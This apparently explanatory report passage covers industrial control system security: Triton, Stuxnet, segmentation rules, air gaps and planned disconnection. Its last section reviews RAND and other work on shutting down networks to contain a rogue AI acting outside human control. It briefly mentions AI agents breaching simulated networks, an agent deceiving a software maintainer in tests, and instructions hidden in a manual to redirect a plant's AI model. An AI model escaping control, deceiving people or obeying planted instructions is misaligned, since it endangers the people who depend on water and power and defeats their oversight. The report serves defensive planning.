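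Schneider Electric, which made the safety controllers, found that their key switch had been set to allow reprogramming. If it had been set to "run", it would probably have blocked the malicious instructions no matter which network the intruders had reached.

The intruders seem to have exposed themselves by mistake. Chemical Processing quotes FireEye, the security company that analysed the attack, as saying that a safety controller entered a "failed-safe state" and shut the process down. Purdue cyberTAP's *The Triton Malware Attack* says instead that a second safety system detected the altered code, but FireEye's account fits the evidence better. Purdue cyberTAP also describes a similar shutdown a couple of months earlier, and says that the plant called investigators only after the second.

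The intruders reached the equipment and gained some control of it, the first two steps to physical harm, but the result was a safe shutdown. Dragos thinks they wanted to disable the safety functions so that a dangerous condition could develop without an automatic response. To cause an explosion, they would also have needed to create that condition.

Attackers commonly use valid passwords in other intrusions too. Dragos' *Launched*, a summary of its 2026 annual review, reports that compromised VPN or jump-host credentials featured in 73% of all the incidents the company has ever responded to. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) reports that 31% in the SANS Institute's main 2026 survey cited compromised credentials shared between IT and OT, which tied with ransomware as the most common type of incident. If the plant had separate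 accounts, a password stolen from the office would not work at the boundary.

### Flaws in the boundary itself

Firewalls, gateways and cellular routers have software flaws of their own, and attackers can reach them. Dragos describes a group it calls Sylvanite that exploits flaws in such devices before most owners have installed the fix, then passes the access to another group, Voltzite, which studies industrial equipment. In one case from the 2026 Iranian-affiliated campaign, the FBI, CISA and other agencies found that the attackers had installed remote-access software on the modems that connected victims' equipment, which gave them a way back in.

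Owners may not hear about a flaw in time. In several cases, Dragos reported flaws that attackers were already exploiting and then waited more than 90 days for the vendor to disclose them, while attacks continued elsewhere.

There is no public case of an AI agent finding a new flaw in a plant's firewall. But the Astra models discovered unfamiliar ways through a hardened simulated network, and boundary devices are a natural target for the same skill. If an attacker has a 10% chance of holding a working exploit for any one boundary device, three different devices in a row would let the attacker through 0.1% of the time, a hundredth as often as one device. If AI raised the chance for each device to 50%, the attacker would get through all three 12.5% of the time, a quarter as often as through one. If the three devices shared one maker and one flaw, the second and third would add no protection.

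The 50% is an assumption, and device makers can use the same models to find and fix flaws first. These fixes help boundary devices more than the controllers behind them, because an operator can usually update a firewall without stopping the process. They do little for a router that nobody has updated since an integrator installed it. Easier flaw-finding therefore widens the security gap between maintained and unmaintained boundaries. A data diode's one-way flow does not depend on software, so the diode remains useful, but only at sites that can do without remote commands.

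### Time and visibility

Even a boundary that eventually fails can slow an intruder and make the intrusion easier to notice. The SANS Institute, commenting on Dragos's 2026 report, writes that in plants with sound architecture the same intrusions were "slower, louder, and easier to manage". Dragos sells monitoring and SANS sells training, so both have an interest in that conclusion, but an older set of cases supports it. Help Net Security describes a study by Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory of 27 publicly disclosed incidents from 2000 to 2022. On average, the early phase of an incident lasted 185 days and left 430 observable traces, 205 of them highly noticeable.

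Those intruders were people, and an AI agent could do the same things faster. The 430 traces they left over 185 days come to about two a day. If an agent left as many in 15 hours, the median time GPT-6.2 Astra took on Zero Energy, it would leave one about every two minutes. This would be harder to mistake for normal work, but staff who review the logs every Monday would find out too late.

Delaying attackers at a network boundary therefore helps little if nobody is monitoring the network. Dragos estimates that fewer than 10% of OT networks worldwide have monitoring in place, according to Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors*. In 56% of Dragos's network penetration tests in 2025, defenders did not detect testers who used the administrative tools already on the machines.

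Detection may also be getting slower. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), a SANS survey of 330 professionals, found that organisations detected nearly half of incidents within 24 hours. In the 2026 survey of 696 people, the figure was 41%, according to *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Help Net Security, 2026). Only 22% of the 2025 respondents, about 73 people, had an incident, so the difference could easily be chance.

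Traffic on control networks is repetitive, so an unusual command stands out more than it would on an office network. A small utility could also set its gateway to close a connection after repeated failed logins, which works even when no one is on duty. Such a rule would have cut short Claude's password attempts at Monterrey.

### How well plants are segmented

Of the reports Dragos wrote for clients in 2025, 81% described poor separation between office and plant networks, according to its *OT Cybersecurity Lessons Learned from the Frontlines*. The reports identified internet-facing systems in 53% and had serious findings about remote access in 49%. These clients are not a random sample, since companies that pay for an assessment may be better prepared than average or may already have suspected a problem.

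SC Media's *Just 13% of network segments are OT-only, says Forescout Research* describes Forescout's direct measurements of 47,700 network segments in 209 organisations, published in September 2026. Of the segments that contained OT devices, only 13% contained nothing else. A well-protected control network may still count as mixed, because a control room needs ordinary Windows computers to run its displays. The figure therefore does not support the conclusion of one expert quoted in the article that only 13% were isolated. The figure for cameras is more worrying. Infosecurity Magazine's *Network Segmentation Failures Expand the Corporate Attack Surface* reports that only 2% of segments with internet-connected cameras contained cameras alone, and that the cameras typically shared a segment with workstations and servers.

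Some devices have no obvious reason to be in a plant. Help Net Security's *Game consoles and Teslas are slipping past OT network segmentation* (2026) reports that Claroty found 963 game consoles at industrial sites, 89.5% of them on production networks. Hospitals had 14,624, mostly for young patients, with 13,939 on production networks. A serious attack is unlikely to start from a console, but a console's presence suggests that nobody is checking what connects to the network.

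Remote access is even harder to keep track of. Christopher found that 31% of respondents had no formal central inventory of active remote-access points, or no inventory at all, and that no more than 13% had fully implemented the recording of remote sessions. *Survey Identifies Gaps in Securing OT Access* reports that 73% of organisations let outside parties into their OT, with an average of 77 such parties each. An operator without a list of these connections cannot apply NCSC's principles until it makes one.

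### What it costs a small operator

The main difficulty for a small utility is probably finding skilled staff time. In Christopher's survey, 60% of respondents named a lack of internal time, budget or staff as an obstacle to secure remote access, and 46% named old equipment that would not work with it. Waterfall Security's *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance* adds that the smallest industrial sites generally lack the expertise to understand NCSC's guidance. Waterfall has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells one-way gateways and advice on using them, but a small town is unlikely to employ a specialist in industrial networks.

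Suppose a utility has 40 stations, and a technician needs half a day at each to replace the router, test the connection and record the set-up. That takes 20 working days, and the technician also has to keep the pumps running. The gateway and jump host then need updates for as long as they are in use, and somebody has to be available to approve the integrator's access when a pump fails at night.

Towns could share these costs by having a county or an integrator run one gateway for all of them. More skilled staff would then maintain it, but an intruder who took over the gateway could reach every town. The operator would need to block traffic between towns and give each town separate accounts.

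A utility that cannot afford the full redesign can get most of its protection against strangers by removing its stations' public internet addresses. Mobile carriers sell private connections to business customers, so this may require little more than a new contract and a visit to each station. This change would have prevented direct attacks like those of July 2026, but not an intrusion through the integrator.

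### Binding rules in North America and the EU

The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) legally require much of the power industry to segment its networks. They apply to the high-voltage grid and larger power stations, and mostly exclude local distribution. Owners classify their systems as high, medium or low impact. They must put high- and medium-impact systems on routable networks inside an "electronic security perimeter" and send outside traffic through identified access points that block everything not explicitly permitted. Remote users must connect through an intermediate system, in effect a jump host, with encryption and a second login factor. Penalties in the United States can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

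The EU's NIS2 directive covers far more sectors, including drinking water, wastewater and health, but is much less specific. It requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures, including supply-chain security, access control and, where appropriate, multi-factor authentication. Segmentation appears only in the preamble, as an example of basic good practice. Each member state writes its own law to apply the directive. The most important operators face fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours.

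CIP's specific rules are easier to enforce than NIS2's general one, because an auditor can check a CIP perimeter against a drawing, while a NIS2 regulator has to judge what was proportionate for a particular waterworks. But specific rules can become outdated. NCSC notes that some sector rules restrict operators' choice of security controls, and asks regulators to retire old designs as better ones appear. A general rule can adapt without a new law, but an operator can also satisfy it on paper while leaving a contractor's modem in place.

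Evidence that mandatory rules reduce harm is weak. Christopher found that regulated sites had about as many incidents as others but roughly half the financial losses and safety effects. However, the survey recorded only about 73 organisations with incidents, and 8% of incidents, or about six, posed a risk to safety or reliability. Six cases are too few for a firm comparison of regulated and unregulated sites. Christopher also led technical work on an earlier version of the CIP standards for the US government, so he is not a neutral judge of them. The much higher rate of standard remote-access controls at regulated sites is more informative, because the rules directly require those controls.

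Both systems have lighter requirements for small operators. A power station normally needs at least 1,500 megawatts at one site to count as medium impact under CIP, so a 20-megawatt wind farm like those in Poland would face the lightest requirements or none. NIS2 generally exempts companies with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in turnover, which could include the owner of a single wind farm. These thresholds make less sense if AI agents allow attackers to target hundreds of small sites with little effort. NERC has drafted stricter rules for low-impact sites, including checks on the identity of remote users, because a coordinated attack on many of them could do as much damage as an attack on one large plant.

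## Air gaps and planned disconnection

An operator can go further than segmentation and leave its control equipment with no network connection to anything else. This air gap prevents an intruder from reaching the equipment over a network by stealing a password or breaking through a firewall. It does not keep out malware that people carry in by hand, as the attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz showed. Air gaps also take up staff time. Australian and American cyber agencies now ask operators to be able to disconnect vital equipment in an emergency and keep it running.

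### How Stuxnet reached the centrifuges

Natanz enriched uranium in gas centrifuges, machines that spin a uranium gas very fast to separate lighter atoms from heavier ones. Siemens controllers ran them in groups of 164. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) identifies two separate attacks in the malware known as Stuxnet. The earlier one closed valves, which raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges. Somebody submitted a copy to an online virus-checking service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. The later attack, from 2009, raised the centrifuges' speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes, and about a month later slowed them almost to a stop before speeding them up again. Each change takes the rotor through speeds at which it vibrates and can break.

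The early version of Stuxnet had to be installed directly on an engineer's computer or arrive on a USB stick, in a project file for the Siemens programming software. The later version could also copy itself between computers on the same network. Langner thinks the attackers had by then lost their direct route to the plant's engineers. According to WeLiveSecurity's *Stuxnet information and resources 3* (2011), researchers at the security company Symantec believed the attackers used five other Iranian organisations as staging posts. People who worked with both those organisations and Natanz could then have unknowingly carried the malware into the plant.

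The pressure attack recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them to the control room in a loop, which hid the rise in pressure from the staff and the alarm software. Langner found that the speed attack instead suspended the controller's normal program, although many accounts say it also replayed recorded readings. Any display that took its readings from the controller would have kept showing the last speed, which looked right because the speed is normally constant. Staff in the hall could have heard the machines slow down if they had taken off their ear protection.

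### How much damage Stuxnet did

The main evidence that Stuxnet caused damage at Natanz is that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, according to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). Iran had deployed about 9,000, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). This model of centrifuge often broke anyway, but the losses were higher than the researchers expected. Langner is more cautious, because nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected and the breakages could have had another cause.

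Langner estimates that Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme by two years, though enrichment continued throughout. He thinks the attackers wanted the centrifuges to wear out early instead of failing all at once. Iran kept a large stock of spares, so a sudden mass failure would not have caused a longer delay.

If the estimates are right, Stuxnet completed all four steps to physical harm without a network connection to the plant. Staff could not quickly undo the effect because they did not know its cause. But the attackers needed very detailed knowledge of one plant, and an attack written in advance is easy to disrupt. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each group, which Langner says would have made the pressure attack useless.

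### USB drives in every known case

ESET (2021) compared all 17 publicly known sets of malware that could pass information across an air gap. All used USB drives, attacked Windows computers and were built at least partly for spying. In most cases the attackers first infected an internet-connected computer, and the malware then waited for someone to plug in a USB drive that would later go into the isolated network. In a few cases there was no connected computer, which suggests the attackers had a helper on site.

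Researchers have also moved data across air gaps by other physical means in laboratories, but ESET found no confirmed attack that did so. A subtler attack could have escaped detection, because security companies learn of new malware mainly from computers that report back to them, and isolated computers do not. Several of the 17 went unnoticed for years. Still, attackers had little reason to develop subtler methods while USB drives worked.

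Later attacks on isolated systems also used removable drives. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* describes how a group called GoldenJackal used USB drives to steal data from isolated government systems in Europe. In December 2025, researchers at the security company Zscaler discovered a campaign by APT37, a North Korean group. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks* reports that the group's malware used removable drives to carry both commands and stolen data.

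### What an air gap does to an AI attacker

An air gap prevents an AI agent from reading each result before it chooses its next action. About half of the malware that ESET studied could only send data out, so attackers could not give it new instructions once it was inside. Even a two-way channel is very slow. If a technician carries an infected USB stick in and out once per working day, an attack of 500 commands, each of which depends on the result of the one before, would take about two years. An agent could put many commands on each stick, but it would have to guess most of their results in advance.

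The agent would also need someone or something to carry its code. It could infect a supplier's software or a contractor's laptop, or deceive a contractor who visits the plant, much as an agent in AISI's tests tried to deceive a software maintainer.

AI could help more with the work done before malware crosses an air gap. Malware like Stuxnet needs no remote control if its developers already know the plant, and much of that knowledge is outside the air gap, in the copies of programs and diagrams that an integrator keeps on its office network. An agent that stole those files could write an attack for that particular plant, but it could not test the attack on the real equipment, correct a mistake or call it off. Stuxnet's developers had the same problem. In August 2010 Iran blocked the malware's connection to their servers, and it kept running.

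An operator could also run an AI model on the isolated network, so that it needs no connection to the vendor. But the model can then choose actions on that network, and an attacker could hide instructions for it in a manual brought in on a USB stick. The air gap would not stop this attack, so the plant's protection would depend on limiting what the model has permission to change.

### What isolation costs

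An air-gapped utility cannot monitor its remote stations from a control room unless it owns a separate network that reaches them. Suppose a utility sends someone to each of its 40 unstaffed pumping stations once a day, and each visit takes half an hour including the drive. The visits would take 140 hours a week, or three and a half full-time jobs, and a pump that failed just after a visit could stand idle for almost a day. One-way gateways can restore remote readings, but not remote control, at sites that can afford them.

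Isolation also makes some security problems worse. Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), a guide for operators, warns that isolated systems miss software updates and that staff rely more on removable drives. Many plants scan those drives on a dedicated computer, which may also stop receiving updates and so fail to recognise new malware. More than three-quarters of the malware ESET studied used malicious shortcut or autorun files on USB drives. In the decade before the study, Microsoft fixed more than ten serious flaws in how Windows handles shortcuts, but an isolated computer is protected only if somebody brings the fixes to it.

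Staff may quietly reconnect the plant to avoid the inconvenience. A technician tired of driving out at night might put a mobile modem in a cabinet, where it could stay for years after the technician has left the job. The guide seems to account for this, because it tells operators to keep checking throughout the isolation that nobody has linked the networks again.

### Why isolated plants turn out to be connected

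Some plants were never fully separate from other networks. Engineers often divide a network with virtual LANs, software settings that make one set of switches behave like several networks. This can look like an air gap on a diagram, but an intruder who controls a switch can change its settings. The agencies call such controls "minimally effective" and accept them only as a temporary measure. By their definition, a physically separate plant shares no switches, routers or servers with other networks.

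The plant may also rely on the office network for services such as checking passwords, synchronizing clocks or storing backups. Each service needs a connection, and staff may discover that connection only when they cut the cable and the operator displays stop accepting logins.

Contractors' computers connect networks in ways that diagrams don't show. Langner uses this to explain how Stuxnet reached roughly 100,000 computers around the world although it did not spread at random across the internet. A contractor who had worked at Natanz might plug the same laptop into a cement plant's network, where other contractors' laptops would pick up the malware. Some of those contractors used VPNs to reach customers in other countries. Each owner may have thought their network was private.

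### Disconnecting only in an emergency

An operator can avoid many of these costs by staying connected in normal times and preparing to cut the links in a crisis. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify*, published on 13 October 2025 (CADE, *Australia issues new CI Fortify guidance to protect critical infrastructure*), encourages operators to be able to isolate vital equipment for three months while maintaining critical services, and to rebuild it quickly if attackers damage it.

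On 28 July 2026, a day after attackers finished locking Minnesota utilities out of their controllers, CISA (2026) announced a more detailed guide, issued jointly with ASD's cyber centre. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on isolating vital systems* lists the FBI and the British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies as partners. The guide specifies only "an extended period", not the three-month target that iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops* reports. The three-month figure comes from the Australian document of 2025 and is not an American target.

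To prepare for disconnection, an operator first lists the smallest set of systems that can deliver the service. It then identifies customers who cannot do without the service, such as hospitals or military bases, and decides how much water or power they need. A utility might find that it can run in isolation if it supplies less than usual. The operator next records every connection to the vital systems, removes those systems' dependence on office services, and builds points where staff can physically cut the links.

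The agencies illustrate gradual disconnection with a fictional electricity transmission company. The table applies its five steps to a water utility.

| Step | Links the operator cuts | What a water utility might lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access for people working remotely | Engineers can no longer fix faults from home |
| 2 | Remote access from elsewhere on the premises | Office staff can no longer open control-room screens |
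| 3 | All links between the plant and other internal networks | Managers no longer receive live production figures |
| 4 | Less important links to other operators' plants | Neighbouring utilities stop exchanging some readings |
| 5 | Everything else | Staff coordinate with suppliers and other utilities by phone |

The operator should decide in advance what would trigger each step. If an attack moves as fast as the quickest ARTEX break-ins, a utility that spends hours debating step 1 may reach step 5 too late. But a utility that disconnects at every warning disrupts its own operations each time, and an attacker could exploit that by causing false alarms.

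Many utilities cannot isolate each site completely, because their pumping stations communicate over a telephone company's network. The agencies advise these utilities to treat that network as hostile and to encrypt the traffic with a dedicated device at each end. Outsiders then cannot read or alter the messages, but the stations still lose contact if the telephone network fails.

Disconnection also does not remove malicious code that is already inside. An intruder with years of access, as Volt Typhoon had, could leave behind a program that acts by itself, as Stuxnet did. Cutting the link stops the intruder from controlling the program, and operators who can rebuild their systems from clean copies can remove it.

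### Whether operators could run isolated for three months

No public exercise appears to have tested a full three months of disconnection. The agencies recommend testing all vital systems together, because testing one alone may miss a service it shares with another. They also recommend keeping a paper copy of the plan, because the digital copy may be on a network that staff have disconnected.

The closest evidence on how long a utility can run disconnected comes from attacks. The Ukrainian power companies attacked in 2015 were still working under constraints two months later, which suggests that a distributor with enough technicians can run that long without its usual remote control. Keeping one person at a plant at all hours takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs before counting holidays and illness. A town like Braham, which has a two-person public works department, would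 probably need outside help to do this for three months.

Hospitals are the least likely to manage three months of disconnection, since few of those surveyed in Europe were confident they could manage even 72 hours without their main patient records. The comparison is imperfect because CI Fortify allows operators to keep vital internal systems running, which could include a hospital's patient records.

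The agencies also expect operators to compete for the same vendors, integrators, fuel and chemicals in a crisis. A drill at one utility would not reveal this problem, because its suppliers would be free to help. A regional exercise in which 30 utilities disconnect on the same day and call the same contractor would be a much better test.

### Cutting networks to stop an AI system

Some researchers have considered disconnection on a far larger scale, to stop an AI system that has spread across many computers and is acting outside human control. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) examines three measures that the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. It does not cover local measures, such as cutting power to one data centre.

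The purpose of a global internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. Vermeer finds this very hard, because the internet has few central points and many of the companies that run its main networks are outside the United States. The system that translates website names into numerical addresses is more centralised. Twelve organisations operate its root servers, nine of them based in the United States. But if those servers were shut down, most lookups would probably still work for about a day because other computers keep copies of the records, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Engineers could also disconnect the busiest exchange points and undersea cables, which would disrupt most traffic but leave other routes open.

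Vermeer lists industrial control systems among the services that an internet shutdown would harm, along with finance, public safety and traffic control. A utility whose pumping stations report over the public internet would lose the ability to monitor all of them at once, without the warning that CI Fortify's gradual plan provides. Operators of an air-gapped plant might notice nothing at first. The shutdown would protect exposed controllers from new commands, but it would also cut off integrators who repair equipment remotely. It would contain the AI without removing it, and people would have to organise the removal without the internet.

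The most extreme measure is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 detonations, which other nuclear powers might mistake for an attack. The pulse could also damage power lines more than the computers running the AI, because long wires pick up more of its energy than short ones and walls shield the equipment behind them. People might therefore lose electricity and water while the AI survived.

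Vermeer's remaining option is to release other software against the AI, either to hunt it down or to use up the computing power it needs. He considers this more promising but highly speculative. Software that consumed computing power wherever it spread could also slow a control-room server, so operators would need a way to keep it out of their plants.

Vermeer concludes that none of the existing tools is likely to work reliably, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing a crisis matters most. This conclusion concerns worldwide measures against an AI that has already spread everywhere. Cutting off a single data centre or company network is much easier and might be enough if people noticed the problem early.

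*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) also covers that earlier stage. Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, so the two papers are not fully independent. He proposes a scale of responses, from isolating a single system, through shutting down networks and computing centres, to cutting off power and production. For accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, he recommends automatic cut-offs like those that stop a nuclear reactor. For an AI that deliberately resists, he wants officials to authorise each measure and keep it in place until they know the threat is gone, because hidden copies could restart once networks return.

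He also recommends designing the cut-off so that, if it fails, the AI is left disconnected. That is sensible for an AI that advises a maintenance planner. If the AI adjusts pumps, the controller must be able to return to its ordinary program as soon as the AI is disconnected, or the disconnection could stop the water.

Cutting off power would harm ordinary infrastructure more directly. Gruetzemacher thinks it would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people, and would reserve it for an imminent loss of human control. A regional blackout might also work poorly at first, because generators could keep data centres running after the pumps in nearby towns had stopped.

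Officials would have to make these decisions without knowing for sure who was attacking. In RAND's exercise on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, Smith and colleagues found that participants playing the president's security advisers needed to know who was responsible before they could shape an international response. Shutting down networks to stop a rogue AI would be a serious mistake if the attacker were a state that wanted that disruption.

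Gruetzemacher argues that better-prepared infrastructure would make officials more willing to order a shutdown when needed, because they would expect it to do less harm. He adds that such preparation could deter an AI system weighing whether to seize control. Utilities that had followed CI Fortify would be part of that preparation, but his priorities are food, medicines and spare power capacity. A waterworks that can run for three months without a network still needs electricity, and it has to stop treating water when its chlorine runs out.
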